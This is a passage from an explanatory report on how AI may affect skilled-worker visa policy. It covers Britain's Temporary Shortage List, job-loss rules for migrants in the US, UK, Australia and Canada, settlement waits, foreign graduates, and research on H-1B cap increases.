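| Wages | Pay rises faster than average | The minimum wage went up, or firms employ fewer juniors |
| Hours | Existing staff work longer | Firms prefer overtime to the cost of hiring |
| Employer evidence | Firms say they cannot recruit | Firms want a wider choice of applicants or lower wages |

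The Migration Advisory Committee's *Temporary Shortage List* (2026), the second report, uses all four and treats none as decisive. A shortage may affect only one region or one job title within an occupation, and small samples make some of the data unreliable. The committee also distinguishes shortage from demand, since employers may want many more data analysts and still find enough of them.

The state of the whole labour market matters too. Britain had a record 1.0 vacancies per unemployed person in 2022 but 0.4 in early 2026. Vacancies fell from about 1.3 million to 0.7 million, while unemployment rose from about 1.3 million to 1.8 million. People under 25 accounted for more than half of that rise. The committee therefore expected fewer occupations to be in shortage than a few years earlier, and hoped that those asking for visa access would explain why they still could not recruit.

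AI can push shortage indicators in opposite directions. If firms hire fewer beginners, vacancies fall, which suggests they have enough staff, but average pay rises, which looks like a shortage.

### How 82 occupations became 28

Britain's Temporary Shortage List is for mid-skilled occupations that the government considers crucial to building critical infrastructure or to its Industrial Strategy, a plan to support sectors such as advanced manufacturing and clean energy. A shortage alone does not qualify an occupation for the list, so restaurant jobs would not be added just because they had stayed unfilled for a long time.

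The government introduced an interim list of 52 occupations in July 2025 and asked the committee to advise on a permanent system. Workers sponsored under the interim list cannot bring partners or children, according to the Home Office's *Spring 2025 Immigration Rules Impact Assessment (Skilled Worker and Care Worker)* (2025). The committee then narrowed the candidate occupations. The visa figures below are yearly averages for 2022/23 to 2024/25 and count workers who applied from abroad.

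| Group | Occupations | Employees | Visas a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as mid-skilled by the visa system | 178 | 11.3 million | 71,000 |
| Mid-skilled in the committee's view | 151 | 9.1 million | 14,000 |
| Potentially crucial to priority sectors | 82 | 5.5 million | 10,000 |
| With a Jobs Plan | 46 | 2.8 million | 8,000 |
| Recommended for the list | 28 | 1.3 million | 4,000 |

Of the 82 occupations, 58 qualified because at least half of their workers were in the priority sectors, and 24 because government departments or others argued for them. To be considered further, an occupation needed a Jobs Plan, in which a department explains how its sector will recruit and train more people in Britain. Departments submitted no plan for 36 occupations, usually because they did not think migration was crucial to those occupations.

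The committee put the other 46 through four tests in a fixed order, and an occupation that failed one did not go on to the next:

1. Is the occupation in shortage, or likely to be?
2. Do the sectors that rely on it have credible plans to make the most of the domestic workforce?
3. Do they manage the risks of abuse and exploitation?
4. Is access to the list appropriate, given the type of work, the type of shortage and the risks?

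Seven occupations failed the shortage test, including marketing associate professionals, sales accounts and business development managers, laboratory technicians and aircraft maintenance workers. The historical data consistently pointed away from a shortage. For example, pay had grown more slowly than the national average. Some of the plans also relied on implausible forecasts. A forecast that assumes growing demand and a flat supply of workers will show a shortage in any occupation.

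Another seven occupations failed because their plans did not identify the cause of the shortage, or relied on general training reforms without explaining how these would help. They included financial and accounting technicians, business sales executives, logistics managers and air-conditioning installers. An occupation short of workers could therefore lose access because a government department had written a poor plan.

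This test is based on the assumption that limiting migration will encourage employers to train residents. Portes accepts that access to foreign workers can weaken the incentive to train, but points out that it can also help firms expand and make training junior staff more worthwhile. He thinks the evidence that restrictions increase training is much weaker than the government suggests. If he is right, air-conditioning firms could lose their foreign recruits and find few British workers to replace them.

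No occupation failed the exploitation test, because the committee did not think its data were good enough to judge individual occupations. It instead identified construction as the sector most at risk and suggested ways to monitor it. Two occupations failed the last test. One was a broad category of designers, which covered so many different jobs that the committee could not be confident all of them were in shortage. The committee also recommended separate treatment for certain dancers, choreographers and musicians, which left 28 occupations.

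Nineteen of the 28 are skilled trades by their occupation codes, including electricians, welders, bricklayers and plumbers. Most of the rest are technicians. The immigration law firm Fragomen notes that the excluded office and creative jobs also include human resources, legal work, writing and photography. The committee expects most of the fall in visas to come from a few office jobs with fairly generic skills, such as marketing and sales. The cut would be small, at about 6,000 visas a year.

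The committee recommended 18 months on the list for all 28 occupations, rather than the full three years, because the plans were weak, and it gave many of them the benefit of the doubt. Welders had one of the stronger cases, with pay and job advertisements generally growing faster than the national trend and some new training under way. Plasterers, floorers and painters only just passed. Their own industry said it was contracting, and the case for a shortage depended mostly on future housebuilding. A place on the list is therefore weak evidence that employers are short of workers now.

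In its *Letter to the Home Secretary on the Temporary Shortage List* (2026), the committee proposed a lighter review before the 18 months end, to check whether the plans had improved.

### An example: fewer vacancies and higher pay

Engineering illustrators, an imaginary occupation, prepare technical drawings. The job requires a level 4 qualification, and most illustrators work in advanced manufacturing. Between 2022 and 2026, vacancies fall from 3,000 to 2,000. Median pay rises faster than the national average, to £40,000, and working hours stay the same. Employers say they have plenty of junior applicants but cannot find experienced people.

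| Measure | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification level | Not skilled enough | Level 4 is below degree level |
| General minimum salary | Not skilled enough | £40,000 is below £41,700 |
| Change in vacancies | No shortage | Employers advertise a third fewer jobs |
| Vacancies against the national trend | Possible shortage | Vacancies nationally fell by about 46% |
| Wage growth | Shortage | Pay rose faster than average |
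| Hours | No sign of a shortage | Staff do not work longer |
| Employer evidence | Shortage of experienced staff | Junior posts attract enough applicants |

The illustrators could qualify only through the shortage list. They would meet the salary requirement if the government followed the committee's advice to require the occupation's median pay, and at least £30,900, for jobs on the list. They would probably pass the shortage test, because the committee accepted any clear data or persuasive argument.

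The next step would be harder, because a department could promise to train more young illustrators but would not get experienced ones if firms had stopped hiring beginners. Its plan would have to explain who would employ the trainees. The occupation would fail if the answer were vague and might get 18 months if it were partly convincing. Exploitation would not have decided the outcome for any occupation in 2026. On appropriateness, the committee might ask whether the skills are specialised and whether access should cover only senior job titles.

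The figures fit two different situations. Firms may be competing for scarce illustrators and raising everyone's pay, while a weak economy reduces the number of posts they advertise. Or AI may have taken over simple drawings, so firms employ fewer juniors, which raises median pay even though nobody gets more than a normal raise. To tell which is true, researchers would need to compare the pay of people with the same experience and count junior and senior vacancies separately. Canadian vacancy data already allow those separate counts.

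### The committee's position on AI

The Migration Advisory Committee considered exposure to AI but did not let it decide any occupation's result. Using data from Skills England, the government's skills agency, it found that around half of the 82 occupations had relatively low exposure. The more exposed ones were mostly analytical jobs in finance and in professional and business services, while construction and installation jobs were among the less exposed.

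The committee treated AI only as background for several reasons. Most studies measure which tasks AI could do, not what has happened to jobs. They also cover a short period and use broad occupational groups that do not match Britain's skill levels or the occupations under review. Surveys of British firms had found efficiency gains but little evidence of large job cuts. The committee thought AI could reduce demand for routine work, especially at entry level, while increasing demand for higher-skilled work that complements AI.

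It is reasonable not to reject a job solely because it is exposed to AI. But for the shortage test, departments also described how employment might change over the next five to ten years. Leaving AI out of that forecast amounts to assuming it will make no difference. Suppose a department expects 20% more engineering projects and therefore 20% more technicians. If AI cuts the labour needed for each project by a quarter, the industry will need 10% fewer technicians than it does now (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9).

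Data analysts do the kind of analytical work most exposed to AI, yet the committee recommended them for visa access after the figures narrowly met its threshold for a shortage. The committee could not tell from its data whether AI would raise or lower demand for them. Giving access for only 18 months limits the harm if the recommendation proves wrong.

AI may also have influenced the results without being a criterion. If it had already reduced hiring in marketing, this would show up in the wage and vacancy data that the committee used to reject marketing jobs, though a weak economy could equally explain the same data. Aircraft maintenance workers failed the same test although their work is largely physical, so low exposure to AI did not guarantee a place.

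The committee plans to consider new evidence on AI at its full reviews, which it expects to hold every three years, with the next in about 2029. The earlier review, before the 18 months run out, would focus on the Jobs Plans. AI agents went from novelty to wide use in less than three years, so an occupation could stay on the list, or off it, long after demand had changed.

### What happens to the interim list

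According to the immigration lawyer Lamont, the interim list and an older list of jobs with lower salary requirements both expire on 31 December 2026, except for the older list's two entries for care workers. The committee proposed giving its 28 occupations access from January 2027 to the end of June 2028. DavidsonMorris' *MAC Recommends 28 Roles for Temporary Shortage List* explains that ministers can reject all or part of this advice. They would have to change the Immigration Rules to carry it out.

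The October Budget adopted the committee's advice on salaries for skilled workers. It described the government's general approach as tightening the system for people with low and medium skills while offering more to highly skilled people. On 25 November, workpermit.com's *UK Shortage List* (2026) still told employers to check the December deadline for assigning certificates to workers in listed occupations. The dates in UK Visas and Immigration's *Immigration Rules archive* (2026) suggest that a new version of the Immigration Rules followed on 30 November.

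If the interim list lapses with no successor, employers will no longer be able to sponsor new electricians, welders or marketing staff. If ministers adopt the committee's list, most manual trades will remain eligible but most office jobs will not. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced a parliamentary inquiry into how occupations are chosen, so the method may change again.

### Australia's Core Skills Occupation List

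Australia's main list for sponsored workers is open to occupations that don't require a degree. The Core Skills Occupation List, which took effect in December 2024 with 456 occupations, includes electricians, carpenters and plumbers as well as software engineers and nurses. A government agency, Jobs and Skills Australia, advised on the list using labour market data and consultations with employers, unions and others.

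Exposure to AI was not a separate criterion for Australia's 2024 list. As in Britain, AI can still affect a decision through the data, for instance if firms advertise fewer programming jobs. Unlike Britain, Australia does not require a sector to produce a training plan before its occupations can be listed, so a shortage of electricians is enough to make a case for listing them.

If Australia removed programmers from its occupation list, employers could still sponsor the best-paid ones through the visa's high-salary stream. Electricians removed from the list would have no such alternative, because that stream excludes trades. Well-paid office workers therefore have a second route to the visa, even when AI can do much of their work.

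### Do degree thresholds select the wrong workers?

Critics can argue that a degree threshold admits the workers AI is most likely to replace and keeps out those it is least likely to replace. The full argument has four premises:

1. Jobs that require a degree are more exposed to AI than other jobs.
2. Exposure will become displacement, so employers will need fewer people in these jobs.
3. Jobs below degree level will continue to need people.
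4. Work visas should go to people whose work will remain in demand.

If all four are true, a degree threshold selects the wrong people.

The first premise is true on average, but Britain's threshold also admits nurses and teachers and excludes some sales, marketing and accounting jobs that are very automatable. Measured by number of visas, the 2025 reforms mainly shut out work that AI cannot do, because care workers received about 49,000 of the 71,000 visas a year that went to occupations treated as mid-skilled. The degree threshold was not the only cause, since the government used a separate rule to close the care worker route to new applicants from abroad.

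The second premise has less support. Total employment in exposed US occupations has not clearly fallen. The largest losses were among young workers without a degree, so a degree threshold would have excluded many of the workers most affected. AI may also complement experienced graduates. The premise could still prove right as AI agents take on longer projects, and it is already more plausible for new graduates than for senior staff.

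Graduates might also adapt. A programmer whose coding work disappears may be able to manage projects, test AI systems or advise clients, and a degree may be a better sign of that adaptability than of skill in a particular job. Sponsorship makes such moves harder, because a Skilled Worker who wants to change occupation normally needs a new application, an eligible job and a willing sponsor. A government that selects people for their adaptability would need to make it easier for them to change occupation.

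On the third premise, a job that AI cannot do may still not be in demand. AI cannot plaster a wall, but a housing slump can leave plasterers without work, and the committee found only a weak case for a shortage of them. Robots may also take over more manual tasks later, which matters more the longer a migrant stays. An electrician on an 18-month shortage list needs work for the next few years, whereas one who settles at 30 may work for more than three decades. Nobody can predict with much confidence whether electricians or engineers will be easier to replace over that period.

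The fourth premise leaves out other aims of visa policy. Britain's general minimum salary exists largely to protect public finances, and Portes cites the committee's finding that effectively all main applicants on the standard Skilled Worker route should contribute more than they cost over their lifetimes. A government could reasonably prefer an engineer who pays high taxes for ten years to a painter with steadier but lower-paid work. But the committee's finding depends on projected earnings, so it would be too optimistic if AI reduced graduates' pay or left many of them unemployed.

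A threshold also determines only whom employers may sponsor. If AI replaced accountants, British firms would sponsor fewer of them even if the threshold stayed the same. A points system that requires no job offer is more likely to select the wrong people.

For employer-sponsored visas, the argument is therefore a stronger criticism of whom the threshold excludes than of whom it admits. Under the degree rule, a firm that needs a welder today cannot sponsor one unless welding is on a list, whatever AI does to graduate jobs. The rule does admit graduates, but AI may reduce demand for their work after they arrive.

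## What happens to migrants who lose the job behind their visa

When a skilled migrant loses a job, the consequences under visa rules depend on the immigration status they held on their last day at work. Suppose a software developer from India moved abroad in December 2022 and loses her job four years later because her employer needs fewer programmers. None of the four countries compared here gives her more time if AI took over her work than if her employer lost a client.

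| Status | Time to find a new sponsor | Work in the meantime | Family | Path to settlement | Unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US H-1B | Up to 60 days | No | Must also leave or change status | Needs a new sponsor | Usually none |
| UK Skilled Worker | Normally 60 days after the Home Office shortens the visa | Not for a new sponsor until it approves a new visa | Visas normally end with hers | Needs a sponsor when she applies | Most benefits barred |
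| Australia, sponsored visa | Up to 180 days at a time, 365 in total | Yes, for other employers | Keep their visas while hers lasts | Usually needs an employer's nomination | None in most cases |
| Canada, permit tied to one employer | Until the permit expires | Only with a new authorisation | Usually keep their permits | Can apply without a job offer | Possible with enough insured hours |
| Canada or Australia, permanent residence | No sponsor needed | Yes | No effect | Already settled | Yes, in Australia after a waiting period |

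In Britain, a sponsor has ten working days to report that a worker has left, and the Home Office then shortens the visa. The worker may therefore have more than 60 days in all after the job ends, but cannot know how many until the Home Office writes to them.

Since July 2024, Australia has let migrants stay for up to 180 days after losing a sponsored job, three times as long as before, but this does not extend their visa. If a migrant on a four-year visa from December 2022 lost her job in December 2026, her visa would run out at the same time. Her best protection would have been for her employer to nominate her for permanent residence, which the rules allow after two years of sponsored work.

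In Canada, the outcome depends on how she arrived. If she came through Express Entry, she has been a permanent resident from the start and may already be a citizen, because permanent residents can apply after about three years in Canada. If she came on a permit tied to one employer, she can stay until it expires but needs permission to work for anyone else. Her four years of Canadian work experience would also earn her points in Express Entry.

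Access to benefits varies in much the same way. US states generally pay unemployment insurance only to people who are free to accept work, which excludes H-1B workers between sponsors. Canada insures permanent residents on the same terms as citizens. Australia makes most new permanent residents wait four years for unemployment payments, so a developer who arrived as a permanent resident in December 2022 would have just completed the wait.

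### Sixty days in the United States, or none

The US grace period lasts up to 60 consecutive days, or until the worker's authorised stay ends if that comes first, and a worker can use it once in each authorised period. Shen (2026) sets out these terms on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*. An H-1B worker can usually start a new job as soon as the new employer files a genuine petition, even if approval comes after the grace period ends. But the employer must first have a labor condition application certified, which can take seven working days, so an offer in the final week may come too late.

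The grace period normally starts the day after the last day for which the employer pays a wage, according to *USCIS Updates Guidance for Nonimmigrant Workers Following an Employment Termination*, a law firm's summary. A worker who stays on the payroll through a month's notice therefore probably has a month longer before the period ends than one who is dismissed at once with a lump sum. A spouse who already has permission to work may keep working during the grace period, but the whole family may have to leave when it ends.

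The 60 days are not guaranteed, because the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can shorten or refuse the period. Fragomen's *United States* (2026) notes that DHS rarely did so until recent months, when refusals became more common. USCIS does not decide whether the period applies until it considers the next application, so a developer could spend seven weeks looking for work, find a sponsor, and then learn that she had been out of status all along.

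On 11 September 2026, DHS proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period. It aims to restore "a direct relationship" between a worker's status and the job it rests on, and to reduce administrative work, according to the official abstract reproduced in NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026). Some workers would become removable as soon as they left their employer, de Guzman (2026) reported in Time's *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas*. The public comment period closed on 10 November, and the change would take effect only after DHS issues a final rule.

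To support its second aim, DHS counts 1.9 million petitions and applications since October 2017 that might have required it to check for a grace period. Shen objects that DHS does not report how many of these needed more than a first look, or how much time abolishing the grace period would save. He also argues that this would create work. Today, a worker can move to a new job with one petition from the new employer. Without the grace period, she would have to apply immediately for another status, such as visitor, and USCIS could not decide the employer's petition until it had approved that application.

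The Chamber represents employers who want to hire these workers, but its procedural argument is sound, though limited. A stronger defence of the proposal is that H-1B status exists for a particular job, so Congress may not have intended people to stay without one. Shen answers that the law lets DHS set the conditions of a stay and does not require people to leave on the day their job ends.

Even now, some workers who lose their jobs can apply for a different status within 60 days instead of leaving. *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment*, a USCIS page since archived, warned that workers may wrongly think they have to leave in that time. Visitor status gives them longer to stay but doesn't allow work, so it mainly helps people with savings.

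### Why Indian workers wait so long for a green card

An Indian worker can be subject to these rules for decades while she waits in the green card queue. Her place in the queue is set by her priority date, which is normally the day her employer asked the Labor Department to certify that it could not find a suitable US worker. Each month the State Department publishes a cut-off date for each country and category, and only people with earlier priority dates can complete their applications.

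Suppose the developer's employer filed for her in December 2024. In December 2026, the cut-off date for Indians in the advanced-degree category was November 2013, so about eleven years of filings are ahead of hers. If each of those years required 30,000 green cards, counting spouses and children, and India received 10,000 a year, clearing one year of filings would take three years and she would wait about 33. If half the people ahead of her gave up, she would wait about 17. These figures are illustrative, since the State Department can move the cut-off date forwards quickly or even backwards, but they show why the wait can be much longer than the eleven years between the cut-off date and her filing.

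A long wait makes a job loss on a temporary visa much more likely:

chance of losing a job at least once = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^years

A worker with a 5% risk of losing their job each year has a 23% chance of losing it at least once over five years, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. If AI doubled the yearly risk to 10%, the chance would be 41% over five years and 88% over twenty. A worker from a country with no queue for permanent residence would face the higher risk on a temporary visa for only a few years.

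If USCIS approved her employer's green card petition before she lost her job, the developer normally keeps her priority date, and so her place in the queue, even if she returns to India. But a new employer usually has to repeat the certification and the petition, which makes her more expensive to hire than a citizen. If USCIS had not yet approved the first petition, she would start again at the back of the queue.

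The queue affects children too. A child who came at age eight will probably turn 21 before a parent near the back of the queue gets a green card. At 21, children generally lose the right to stay as dependants and need a separate visa, often as foreign students in the country where they grew up.

### Searching for work against a deadline

A deadline reduces the chance of finding a suitable job, and the reduction is greatest when jobs are scarce. Suppose the developer has an 8% chance each week of receiving an offer she wants from an employer willing to sponsor her. Over about 60 and 180 days, her chances are:

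- 1 − 0.92⁸ = 49% in eight weeks
- 1 − 0.92²⁶ = 89% in twenty-six weeks

If employers cut hiring by half and her weekly chance falls to 4%, her chance of success drops to 28% within the American deadline of eight weeks and 65% within the Australian deadline of twenty-six. That is a fall of more than two fifths in the American case but only about a quarter in the Australian one. The same fall in demand for programmers can therefore force more migrants to leave a country with a shorter deadline.

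The deadline also changes which offers a worker should accept. Suppose the developer has two weeks left, an offer of $110,000, and a 30% chance of getting one of $140,000 if she waits. If the better offer doesn't come, she returns to India, where she would earn $40,000. Waiting is worth (0.3 × $140,000) + (0.7 × $40,000) = $70,000 on average, so she should take the $110,000. A citizen in the same position could keep looking and eventually earn $130,000. For the citizen, waiting is worth (0.3 × $140,000) + (0.7 × $130,000) = $133,000 on average, minus a few months' pay lost while searching, so the citizen should probably wait. An employer who knows about the deadline can therefore offer the visa holder less.

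Visa holders also have fewer employers to choose from. Many small firms do not sponsor anyone, and firms that have recently dismissed US workers face extra scrutiny under the layoff order of September 2026. If AI causes layoffs across an industry, the companies that know the developer's skills best may be least willing to file a petition for her.

These calculations explain why sponsored workers may accept worse offers, but not how often they do. The main US studies of AI and employment do not identify H-1B workers, so they cannot show how many laid-off visa holders found a new sponsor, accepted a pay cut or left the country. The 1.9 million filings in the DHS proposal don't show this either, because they include people who never lost a job. DHS acknowledges that abolishing the grace period could cost workers income, but Shen points out that it gives few numbers for such effects.

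To find out what happens to these migrants, researchers would need to link visa records to tax records. They could then compare H-1B workers with permanent residents of the same age, occupation and former employer after a mass layoff, and follow their pay for several years. They would have to include people who left the country, since the average pay of those who remained could rise just because the least successful had gone. To isolate the effect of AI, they would also have to compare layoffs in occupations with different exposure to it.

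### Britain's ten-year wait for settlement

The British government has decided to keep many sponsored workers on temporary visas for longer. It consulted on its plan, called "earned settlement", from November 2025 and announced the final version on 2 November 2026. The Home Office's *Home Secretary unveils new rules for migrants settling in the UK* (2026) gives the new default wait for settlement as ten years, with five years for people earning more than £50,271 and some public service workers, and three for the highest earners. Ministers put the threshold for the three-year wait at £125,000.

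In early December 2026, the government had decided on the plan, but most of it was not yet in force. The government intended to publish the first rules that month and apply them from January 2027, with more changes in 2027 and 2028, according to *Making sense of the government’s earned settlement plans* (2026), a guide by the migrants' rights charity Right to Remain. The settlement rules in force when someone applies generally govern their application, so the longer wait will also cover many people who came expecting to settle after five years. The Home Office estimates that more than 500,000 people will wait longer than five years.

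*How earned settlement will affect UK research* (Salmon, 2026) explains that the higher earnings count towards the five-year path only if the applicant has had them in at least three of the previous five years. A developer who lost her job in year four, having earned £60,000 a year since arriving, would already have met this condition. She would still need a new sponsor, but a pay cut in her fifth year would not lengthen her wait.

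The result is different for a developer who started on a lower salary. Suppose she earned £42,000 for two years and £55,000 for the next two before losing her job. If a new sponsor pays £51,000, she completes a third year above the threshold and can settle after five years. If the sponsor pays £48,000, which the lower going rates planned for spring 2027 may allow, she has only two such years and may have to wait up to ten. A £3,000 difference in one year's pay could therefore keep her dependent on a sponsor for several more years. She has a reason to hold out for the higher salary, but waiting risks missing the 60-day deadline.

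A few months without work would not usually stop someone from meeting the other earnings rule. On the ten-year path, applicants will normally need to have earned at least £12,571 in five of the seven years before they apply. A developer paid £50,000 a year who is unemployed for six months of it still earns £25,000. Claiming benefits could matter more. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood told Parliament that people who have claimed benefits will need five continuous years without them before applying (Mahmood (2026), in *Earned settlement*). Most Skilled Workers cannot claim them, but the rule may affect partners and people who move to a different visa.

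The final plan is more generous to families than the government's 2025 proposal, which set separate waiting periods for partners, so a developer might have settled years before her husband. Under the final plan, a partner who arrives with the main visa holder can settle at the same time. A partner who joins later must complete the same period of residence, counted from their own arrival.

Doubling the wait for settlement from five to ten years will decide whether some sponsored workers can stay at all, because they will have more time in which to lose the job their visa depends on. If the risk of losing it is 5% a year, the chance of losing it before settlement rises from 23% to 40%. The government argues that the reform changes when people gain permanent rights, not whether they may stay. But its reply to MPs, in the Home Affairs Committee's *Routes to Settlement* (2026), makes this point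 about migrants "who continue to meet the conditions of their immigration route", and a sponsored worker who loses her job no longer meets them.

Portes objects that the proposals would make it harder for migrants to change jobs and to integrate. The objection is plausible because sponsorship already makes it hard to change occupation, join a start-up or become self-employed, and a longer wait prolongs those limits. These limits matter more if AI changes which skills employers need.

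However, the reform could also encourage some people to move to better-paid jobs, which may shorten their wait. This would help developers in London more than university researchers. Salmon notes that many postdoctoral researchers and technicians earn less than £50,271 and will face the ten-year wait. He quotes the MP Stella Creasy, who understood that about 200,000 people in this position work outside public services and care and have no British spouse. Portes objected before the government announced the final version, so he did not test its effects, which nobody can measure until the rules have been in force for some time.

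### Migrants admitted on points

For a migrant who arrives as a permanent resident, the danger is unemployment or a job that requires much less education than she has. Picot and Mehdi (2024) provide the best Canadian evidence in *The provision of higher- and lower-skilled immigrant labour to the Canadian economy*. They used the 2021 census to study people aged 20 to 60 who had become permanent residents in 2018 or 2019 and had full-time jobs in May 2021.

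| Group | Management or professional jobs | Technical jobs and skilled trades | Lower-skilled or labouring jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Canada | 36% | 35% | 30% |
| Federal Skilled Worker Program | 67% | 19% | 14% |
| Canadian Experience Class | 65% | 24% | 11% |
| Provincial programmes | 41% | 29% | 30% |
| Spouses and dependants of economic immigrants | 36% | 24% | 40% |

The first three immigrant rows count only main applicants. The Federal Skilled Worker Program is the closest to a pure points test. About two thirds of its immigrants had management or professional jobs, nearly twice the share among people born in Canada, so selection on points worked fairly well for those in full-time work. Still, about one in seven had a job that usually requires a high school diploma or less. That share was higher for provincial programmes, but this is harder to call a failure because some provinces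 deliberately recruit cooks, cleaners and labourers.

Across all types of immigrant, 31% of those with a bachelor's degree and 17% of those with a graduate degree were in lower-skilled or labouring work. The share in such work was 22% among those who had completed their education in Canada and 32% among those who had completed it in India. Some of this gap may reflect language, work experience or the mix of subjects rather than how employers treat foreign degrees.

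Local experience seems to help too. People who had held a Canadian work permit before becoming permanent residents were less likely to be in lower-skilled or labouring work (28%) than those who had not (43%). But many in the second group were relatives or refugees, whom the government did not select for their skills, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of a permit.

All these figures leave out people without full-time work. Suppose 100 engineers arrive, 70 find full-time jobs, and 10 of those jobs are lower-skilled. By this method, 14% are in lower-skilled work, but 40 of the 100 lack a full-time job that uses their skills. The census also took place during the pandemic, which disrupted many lower-paid industries. March 2024 data on newer arrivals showed a similar overall pattern, but the sample was too small for a detailed breakdown.

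Even when the main applicant does well, a spouse may end up in lower-skilled work. Forty percent of employed spouses and dependants were in lower-skilled or labouring jobs, almost three times the share among federal skilled workers. If a developer loses her job to AI, the household may have to live on her husband's pay, which may well come from a shop or warehouse job.

Picot and Mehdi's results cannot show whether AI has pushed points-tested migrants into worse jobs, because the census data predate ChatGPT and the 2024 survey data lack detail, but the results do provide a baseline. Researchers could use Canada's May 2026 census to compare recently arrived programmers with recently arrived nurses and engineers, before and after AI could write most routine code. If the share of trained programmers in lower-skilled jobs grew without a similar change for nurses, that would suggest Canada was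 admitting people for skills that employers no longer wanted. The number of Canadian programmers under 30 has already stopped growing, which is some cause for concern about younger arrivals.

### Foreign graduates looking for a first job

Foreign students face a deadline before they have had a skilled job. In the United States, Optional Practical Training (OPT) allows graduates to work for 12 months, and those with science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) degrees can add 24. A graduate on OPT may spend no more than 90 days unemployed in the first 12 months, or 150 days in total with the STEM extension. Someone who needs four months to find a first job can therefore lose the right to stay.

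The UK's Graduate visa lasts three years for people with a doctorate and two years for most others, but the two years will fall to 18 months for anyone who applies from January 2027. Large employers often hire graduates once a year, so the change can leave a graduate with one realistic recruitment round instead of two. After the visa expires, she needs a sponsored, degree-level job that pays enough for a Skilled Worker visa.

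These visas therefore require graduates to find a first skilled job in the part of the labour market where hiring of young people in exposed occupations has fallen most. In the United States, graduates must also win the H-1B lottery. If an entry-level candidate has a 20% chance each year, a STEM graduate with three attempts has a 49% chance of winning (1 − 0.8³), while a business graduate with one attempt has a 20% chance. A STEM graduate who loses a job early in the three years can lose one or more of those attempts.

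OPT is the main route from American universities into skilled work for foreign graduates. Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2026), in *Brain Freeze*, found that about 78% of foreign STEM graduates enter the US workforce immediately after their degree: 63.7% through OPT, 13.6% directly on an H-1B and 0.5% on another work visa. The administration has announced that it will restrict OPT, and DHS has proposed fees of up to $100,000 for it.

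Clemens and colleagues estimated that if a third fewer foreign STEM graduates entered the US workforce each year, the country would in the long run have 6.2% fewer STEM workers with at least a bachelor's degree and 11.4% fewer with a doctorate. The loss is larger among workers with a doctorate because about half of them are foreign-born, compared with 30% of all graduates in STEM jobs. The researchers considered two ways the drop in entrants could happen. New restrictions could discourage people from studying in the United States, or enrolment could stay the same while the end of OPT forced more graduates to leave.

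They then estimated how much output would be lost with a smaller workforce. Annual productivity growth would fall by 0.08 to 0.16 percentage points, leaving the economy roughly 0.8% to 1.6% smaller after ten years, a loss of $240 billion to $481 billion a year. The range depends on earlier research about how much STEM workers raise the productivity of everyone else. The estimated fall in graduates is also uncertain because it relies partly on surveys of what students said they would do, and some may come or stay despite the restrictions.

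The scenarios describe the effects of policy rather than AI. The number of graduates could fall similarly if employers stopped offering them first jobs, but the economic loss might be smaller because AI would be doing some of their work. The loss could also be larger if AI made the best researchers more productive and the country had fewer of them. Clemens and colleagues note that 70% of the leading American AI firms, measured by venture capital, have an immigrant co-founder who first came as a student. Nobody can tell at graduation which students will start such companies, and a rule requiring a junior job within a few months may send some of them home.

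## Whether AI removes the need for skilled immigration

Some people conclude that if AI threatens the jobs behind work visas, rich countries should stop recruiting abroad. One is Alex Karp, chief executive of the US data and AI software company Palantir. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, he said AI would displace so many jobs that countries would no longer need mass immigration, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir CEO Says AI to Make Large-Scale Immigration Obsolete* (2026). He said each country would have "more than enough jobs" for its own people, especially those who had learned a trade, but he made an exception for immigrants with "a very specialized skill".

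Karp said at the same event that AI "will destroy" humanities jobs (Munis, 2026, *Palantir CEO says AI ‘will destroy’ humanities jobs*). He was more hopeful about workers without degrees, calling them "very valuable, if not irreplaceable" because they can learn different work very quickly (Fox Business, *Palantir CEO suggests AI 'bolsters civil liberties,' warns Europe falling behind US*). Palantir sells AI, so Karp has an interest in high estimates of what it can do.

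His exception could cover almost all skilled visas or almost none. US law already reserves the H-1B for jobs that require highly specialized knowledge, so a generous reading would spare the whole programme, while a strict one might spare only a few researchers. On the strict reading, the argument runs as follows:

1. Countries admit skilled migrants to fill jobs.
2. AI will do those jobs.
3. Citizens who lose their own jobs to AI will need the jobs that remain.
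4. Countries should therefore end large-scale skilled immigration.

Firms will stop sponsoring migrants for work that AI does as well for less, so AI's ability to do a job is not enough to justify banning employer-sponsored visas for it. A ban would change the outcome only where the employer still prefers the migrant, so the case for it depends on whether citizens need that job.

### What skilled migrants add besides their own labour

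Governments also admit skilled migrants to raise productivity, encourage innovation, increase tax revenue and slow the ageing of the workforce. *Long-Run Effects of H-1B Immigration on the U.S. Economy* (Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether skilled immigration achieves the first two aims by studying the largest change ever made to the H-1B cap. Congress raised the cap from 65,000 to 115,000 for fiscal 1999 and 2000, and to 195,000 for 2001 to 2003, after which it returned to 65,000. The increases allowed 490,000 more visas over the five years than the old cap would have.

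The firms that sponsored the most workers changed greatly over time, but the industries did not. Computer systems design always received the largest share, between 22% and 53% of the visas. Abramitzky and colleagues could therefore estimate how many extra workers the higher cap offered each industry:

exposure = 490,000 × industry's share of H-1B visas ÷ industry's workers × 100

An industry with 2% of the visas and 490,000 workers would have an exposure of 2, meaning two additional H-1B workers for every 100 existing workers.

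Comparing industries directly would have exaggerated the benefits, because those that hired the most H-1B workers were already growing faster during the 1990s technology boom. For each industry, the researchers therefore built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other industries with similarly educated workers whose incomes had followed the same path from 1980 to 2000. They then checked whether industries with more H-1B exposure than their controls also had higher incomes afterwards.

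Most of the gains went to people outside STEM occupations. Each extra point of exposure raised the long-run income of native-born graduates in non-STEM jobs by about 1.2%. In computer systems design, native-born non-STEM workers earned about 15% more in the long run. Immigrants who had arrived before 1998 also gained. Native-born graduates in STEM jobs, who competed most directly with the newcomers, had a small loss. The effects on employment varied with the method, but the researchers found no robust evidence that native-born graduates lost jobs.

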